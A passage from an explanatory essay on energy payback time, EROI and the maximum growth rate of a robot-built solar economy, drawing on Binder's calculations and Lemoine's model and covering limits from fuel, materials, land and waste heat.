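Binder's first three calculations use production methods that companies have already run at scale, so new technology might allow faster growth. But any energy system takes energy to build, which limits growth even if labour is free and permits are granted instantly.

### The payback limit

Suppose an energy system delivers power P, and each extra watt takes as much energy to build as that watt delivers in a time τ, the energy payback time. If the owners put a fraction s of the output into building more, the system grows by

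dP/dt = s × P / τ

Its growth rate is therefore s/τ, which cannot exceed 1/τ. The table shows the results for solar panels that take one year to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth rate per year | Increase after one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 172% | 8 months |
| 50% | 0.5 | 65% | 17 months |
| 25% | 0.25 | 28% | 2.8 years |
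| 10% | 0.1 | 11% | 7 years |

Panels also wear out. If each one lasts L years, the growth rate g satisfies

g = (s / τ) × (1 − e^(−gL))

With a 20-year life this hardly changes the first three rows, but it lowers the last rate from 0.1 to 0.08.

A one-year energy payback is realistic for solar power. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in the *Photovoltaics Report* of the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, put the energy payback time of solar installations at about one year and their lifetime at about 20 years. The previous year's edition (Fraunhofer ISE, 2025) gives payback times of 0.9 years in southern Europe and 1.1 years in the north. It also reports that manufacturers cut the silicon in each watt of solar cells from about 16 grams in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024. Such payback estimates usually count the panels' output by the substitution method, and payback takes longer if only the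 electricity itself is counted.

If solar panels take one year to repay the energy used to make them, growing solar output by 30% a year uses energy equal to about 26% of that output. Most of this energy now comes from the coal-heavy Chinese grid, so existing panels don't have to supply it. By drawing on older sources, a small industry can grow faster than 1/τ for a while, where τ is the energy payback time, but the energy system as a whole cannot.

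### Payback and energy return

If a source needs nearly all its energy input at the start, its EROI, the ratio of energy delivered to energy spent, is its lifetime divided by its payback time:

EROI = L / τ

A solar panel that lasts 20 years and takes one year to generate the energy used to make it has an energy return on investment (EROI) of 20. An energy system that is not growing must use 1/EROI of its output to make replacements, which is 5% for these panels. At an EROI of 5 it would use 20%, and at 2 it would use half. Analysts call the steep rise in this share at low EROI the net energy cliff.

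EROI alone does not show how fast a source can grow, because fast growth depends more on a short energy payback time than on a long plant life. A plant that lasts 100 years and takes five years to produce the energy used to build it also has an EROI of 20, but a system of such plants could grow by at most 0.2 a year, a fifth of the limit for the panels.

### Solar power in an automated economy

In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculates payback times from the same American input-output tables as before. He again assumes that robots do all the work and plants run day and night, and he leaves out buildings and equipment that only human workers need. He compares the existing mix of fuels with an economy that runs entirely on electricity from solar farms. Each payback time counts only the industry's own product, so the fuel for power stations appears in the row for oil and gas.

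| | Existing energy mix | All-electric economy with solar farms |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time, electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Payback time, oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Payback time, machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback time, iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Maximum growth rate of the economy, per year | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| Doubling time at that rate | 7 months | 17 months |

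Solar power slows growth because a solar farm needs nearly all its energy input before it produces any energy, while a gas plant burns most of its fuel while running. Even if energy were free, industries such as machine tools and steel would limit the maximum growth rate to about 1.5, up from 1.15.

### A lighter design

Binder starts with materials to estimate how much better solar power could get. Chemistry sets a minimum for the energy needed to turn ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice that minimum, so improving them could save at most about half the energy they use. Using less material would help far more. Today's panels are heavy mainly because they have to survive outdoors for decades. They would not need to last that long in an economy that doubled every few months, so they could be lighter.

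His panel is a plastic film designed to last one year. A machine unrolls it on the ground and fixes it with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with more than 10 kilograms for an ordinary panel. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, do the work of silicon. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts averaged over day and night, so it repays its energy in

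4.1 million joules ÷ 40 watts ≈ 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours

A usable power system also needs cables, converters, transmission lines and storage. Binder uses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They lose about 45% of the energy put into them, but their main ingredient is very cheap. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the whole system takes 0.90 megajoules per watt to build and generates that much energy in 10.4 days. The panels account for 1.8 of those days, the batteries for 2.0, and the electrical equipment for 6.6. If every material were made with the minimum energy its chemistry requires, the total would be 3.4 days.

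If that were the whole cost, the system could double in about a week. But the factories that make its parts also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy they are always new. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules (TJ) to build. It then produces 810 tonnes of metal a year, which takes about 62 TJ to make. The cell must run for about 16 days before the energy used in production equals the energy used to build it. Faster growth leaves less time to spread that cost, so the payback time rises with the growth rate:

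τ = 10.4 + 154 × g

with τ in days and g per day. The 154 adds up the same effect for all 36 manufacturing steps. Since g cannot exceed 1/τ,

154 × g² + 10.4 × g = 1

which gives g ≈ 0.054 a day, or a doubling in 13 days. Delays in making materials, building factories and waiting for sunrise lengthen this to 16 days. When Binder assumes factories as expensive as today's, and ignores delays, he gets 32 days.

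He also considered fossil fuels, nuclear power and algae. Fossil fuel and nuclear plants could in principle also produce as much energy as was used to build them within days or weeks, but fuel reserves are finite and reactors are large and slow to build. Algae can double every couple of hours, but they cannot produce electricity.

### What nobody has built yet

Perovskite cells are the least proven part of the panel. Silicon made up about 98% of the panels manufactured in 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE. Binder assumes that mass-produced film would turn 25% of sunlight into electricity, and small laboratory cells of the same type have reached 28%. Perovskites break down when they get wet, so a barrier only a thousandth of a millimetre thick on each face of his film has to keep water out for a year. A catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, though replacing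 it with a simpler one would lower the battery's efficiency only slightly.

The design also needs abundant robots, which would have to build most factories in two to three weeks. Binder used AI models to help design the system and estimate the size and construction time of its factories. Nobody has built such a factory at that speed, and delays would slow growth considerably. If six months passed between spending the energy and getting the first power, his equations would give a doubling time of about two months. A year's delay would increase this to more than three months.

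These figures are limits on energy growth alone. Binder accepts that robots and computer chips, which need far longer supply chains, could hold growth back more. Once growth slows, durable panels would also be a better choice than panels that last only a year, because owners would have to replace the whole fleet of one-year panels annually. Making the replacements would use only about 3% of energy output, but at today's level of energy use they would contain roughly 500 million tonnes of iron each year.

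### Which energy sources can drive growth

Panels that help make more panels also matter in standard economic theory. In *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, Lemoine (2025) adds energy to a model in which labour and capital produce goods. He finds that whether output per person could keep rising without any improvement in technology depends on how people obtain their energy.

| Type of energy | Example | What limits it | Output per person without better technology |
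|---|---|---|---|
| Harvested | Firewood | A fixed amount of land | Falls as the population grows |
| Mined | Coal | Workers and machines needed for every ton | Constant |
| Tapped | Oil | Finding and drilling new deposits | Constant, or falling if wells return too little energy |
| Manufactured | Solar panels | The labour, machines and energy needed to make panels | Constant, falling or rising |

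Only manufactured energy can drive growth by itself, because people don't have to find new deposits and each solar panel produces energy for years with little further work. But if making panels also takes human labour, and the number of workers stays the same, each extra unit of energy adds less to panel production than the one before. For example, if production is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of energy, doubling the energy raises production by only 41%.

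Lemoine finds two ways round this. If energy can replace labour and machinery easily enough in making panels, and produces enough new panels, then energy alone can sustain growth. The other way is to have robots make the panels. The number of panels R then changes by

dR/dt = a × B^k × E^(1−k) − λR

where B is the number of robots making panels, E is the energy they use, a measures their productivity, k is the weight of robots in production, and λ is the share of panels that wear out each year. Doubling both robots and energy doubles the production of new panels. If robots and energy can also make more robots, nothing in the loop depends on the number of people. Growth still requires panels and robots to be productive enough to outpace wear and population growth.

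Lemoine also sets a minimum for EROI, which must stay above 1 plus the rate of population growth to keep energy per person from falling. For a population growing by 1% a year, the minimum is 1.01. The other minimums he cites are higher, ranging from 1.1 to 15, but they measure something different. His EROI compares the energy spent on new sources at one moment with the resulting growth in energy supply, while the usual measure covers a source's whole life. He also warns that a low or falling EROI does not prove that energy is running short, because EROI can fall while energy becomes more abundant.

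In a May 2025 version of the paper, Lemoine simulated an economy in which energy replaces other inputs to making solar panels. Output per person grew by only 0.2% to 0.3% a year, far below Binder's rates. The simulation had no robots, and people still produced the final goods. In the later December version, he describes the quantitative work as unfinished. The model is therefore better evidence that solar power could sustain growth than of how fast the economy would grow.

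### Whether a fast transition would starve the economy

Some researchers, including King and van den Bergh, warn that building a renewable system quickly could make energy scarcer for the rest of society during the transition. Two studies that Lemoine cites, by Trainer and by Capellán-Pérez and colleagues, put the EROI of a whole renewable system at around 5, much lower than the 20 for solar installations.

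An energy system with an EROI of 5 and a 20-year life has an energy payback time of four years. If it grew at a rate of 0.1 a year, construction and replacement would use 46% of its output, compared with 12% for a system with a one-year payback time. If the four-year system grew at 0.25 a year, they would use all of its output.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to count the storage, long transmission lines and spare capacity that a whole system includes. In Binder's design, these components and the other electrical equipment take five times as much energy as the panels. Other researchers, including Diesendorf and Wiedmann, argue that renewables already have a fairly high EROI and will improve.

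The critics' worry is premature at the present pace. If the energy payback time is one year, making the panels installed in 2025 took roughly 7 EJ, a little over 1% of world energy supply. If it is four years, making them took about 5%. Making ten times as many each year would take about 12% of today's supply with a one-year payback, which is a lot but possible, and nearly half with a four-year payback, which would justify the worry.

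### Fossil fuels and carbon

Growth would eventually reach limits on fuel, materials, land and heat, whatever the payback time. The table shows how many times today's 19 terawatts (TW) would have to double to reach each limit. It assumes all energy comes from the source in question, except in the rows for carbon and oil, which keep today's mix of fuels.

| Limit | Energy supply when reached | Doublings from 19 TW |
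|---|---|---|
| Caesium reserves | about 60 TW | 1.7 |
| Iodine reserves | about 70 TW | 1.9 |
| Carbon dioxide for 2°C of warming | 110–190 TW | 2.5–3.3 |
| Oil reserves | 170–320 TW | 3.1–4.1 |
| Tin reserves | about 480 TW | 4.7 |
| Copper reserves | about 1,100 TW | 5.9 |
| Waste heat equal to today's greenhouse warming effect | about 1,500 TW | 6.3 |
| All land covered with solar panels | about 6,000 TW | 8.3 |

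Oil and carbon have ranges because they depend on total use over time. If yearly use starts at U and doubles every T years, total use over n doublings is

U × (2^n − 1) × T / ln 2

Faster growth uses less fuel on the way to any given level. The ranges are for doubling times of four years and two years.

The world burns about 38 billion barrels of oil a year and has proven reserves of roughly 1.7 trillion. If consumption doubled every four years, those reserves would last a little over three doublings, or about 13 years. Deming's figure of 10 trillion barrels for the total resource would add only about two and a half doublings.

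Carbon would become a problem sooner. Burning fossil fuels releases about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and about a trillion more tonnes would probably bring global warming to 2°C. If energy use doubled every four years, we would emit that much in ten years. People could choose to keep burning fuel past this limit and accept the damage. Binder estimates that all fossil fuel reserves contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon, enough to make nearly 3.7 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

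### Materials and land

Caesium and iodine would run short first because Binder's perovskite needs both. Supplying 100 TW would take 0.31 million tonnes of caesium, and known reserves are at most 0.19 million. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more. Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible, and ordinary silicon panels need neither element.

Reserves are only what companies can mine profitably with present methods, and estimates of them have often risen. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. His argument is convincing over decades but less so over a few years. Even his 18 TW design needs 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, about fifty years of present mine output. His figures also include only the material in use at one time. Without recycling, panels replaced every year would use up the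 caesium reserves in about three years.

Tin and copper would last longer. In Binder's table, a 1,000 TW system would cover only about a sixth of the world's land but need 884 million tonnes of copper, out of reserves of 980 million. This contradicts his statement that copper would run short only after panels covered most of the land. Even the larger estimate of copper resources, 1,500 million tonnes, would allow only about half a doubling more. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, as it already does in long-distance power lines.

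At 40 watts per square metre, supplying today's 19 TW would take about 475,000 square kilometres of panels, or 0.3% of the world's land, ignoring storage and transmission losses. After five doublings, panels would cover 10% of the land. People would surely object long before panels reached farms, forests and towns. Growth at Binder's rate of one doubling every 16 days could not last long, because panels would go from supplying 19 TW to covering all land in about four and a half months.

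### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. Spread over the planet's surface, today's 19 TW comes to

19 × 10^12 watts ÷ 510 × 10^12 square metres ≈ 0.04 watts per square metre

Greenhouse gases and other human influences now trap about 3 watts per square metre, about 80 times the waste heat from today's energy use. Waste heat would reach that level if energy use grew to about 1,500 TW, and would eventually warm the planet by about two more degrees.

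This limit applies most directly to fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, but they are often darker than the ground. In a bright desert, a panel might absorb an extra 50 watts per square metre while delivering 40 watts of electricity. If panels covered all land and absorbed 10% more of the sunlight than the surface they replaced, they would add about 6 watts per square metre averaged over the whole planet, so heat would become a serious problem before land ran out.

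Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, thermodynamics and the Earth's finite heat capacity will be its main constraint in the coming decades. But heat capacity only delays warming, and the lasting limit is how fast the planet can radiate heat. AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 and would need almost 16 doublings to reach 1,500 TW. Even at the ten-month doubling time of the largest sites, that would take 13 years. After about eight years, data centres would need more power than the whole world uses now.

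How soon total energy supply would reach physical limits depends on its growth rate. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* calculates that energy use growing tenfold each century would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years. Waste heat would cause serious warming much earlier. At the 2025 growth rate of 1.7%, it would match today's greenhouse effect in about 260 years, or in less than 13 years if energy supply doubled every two years.
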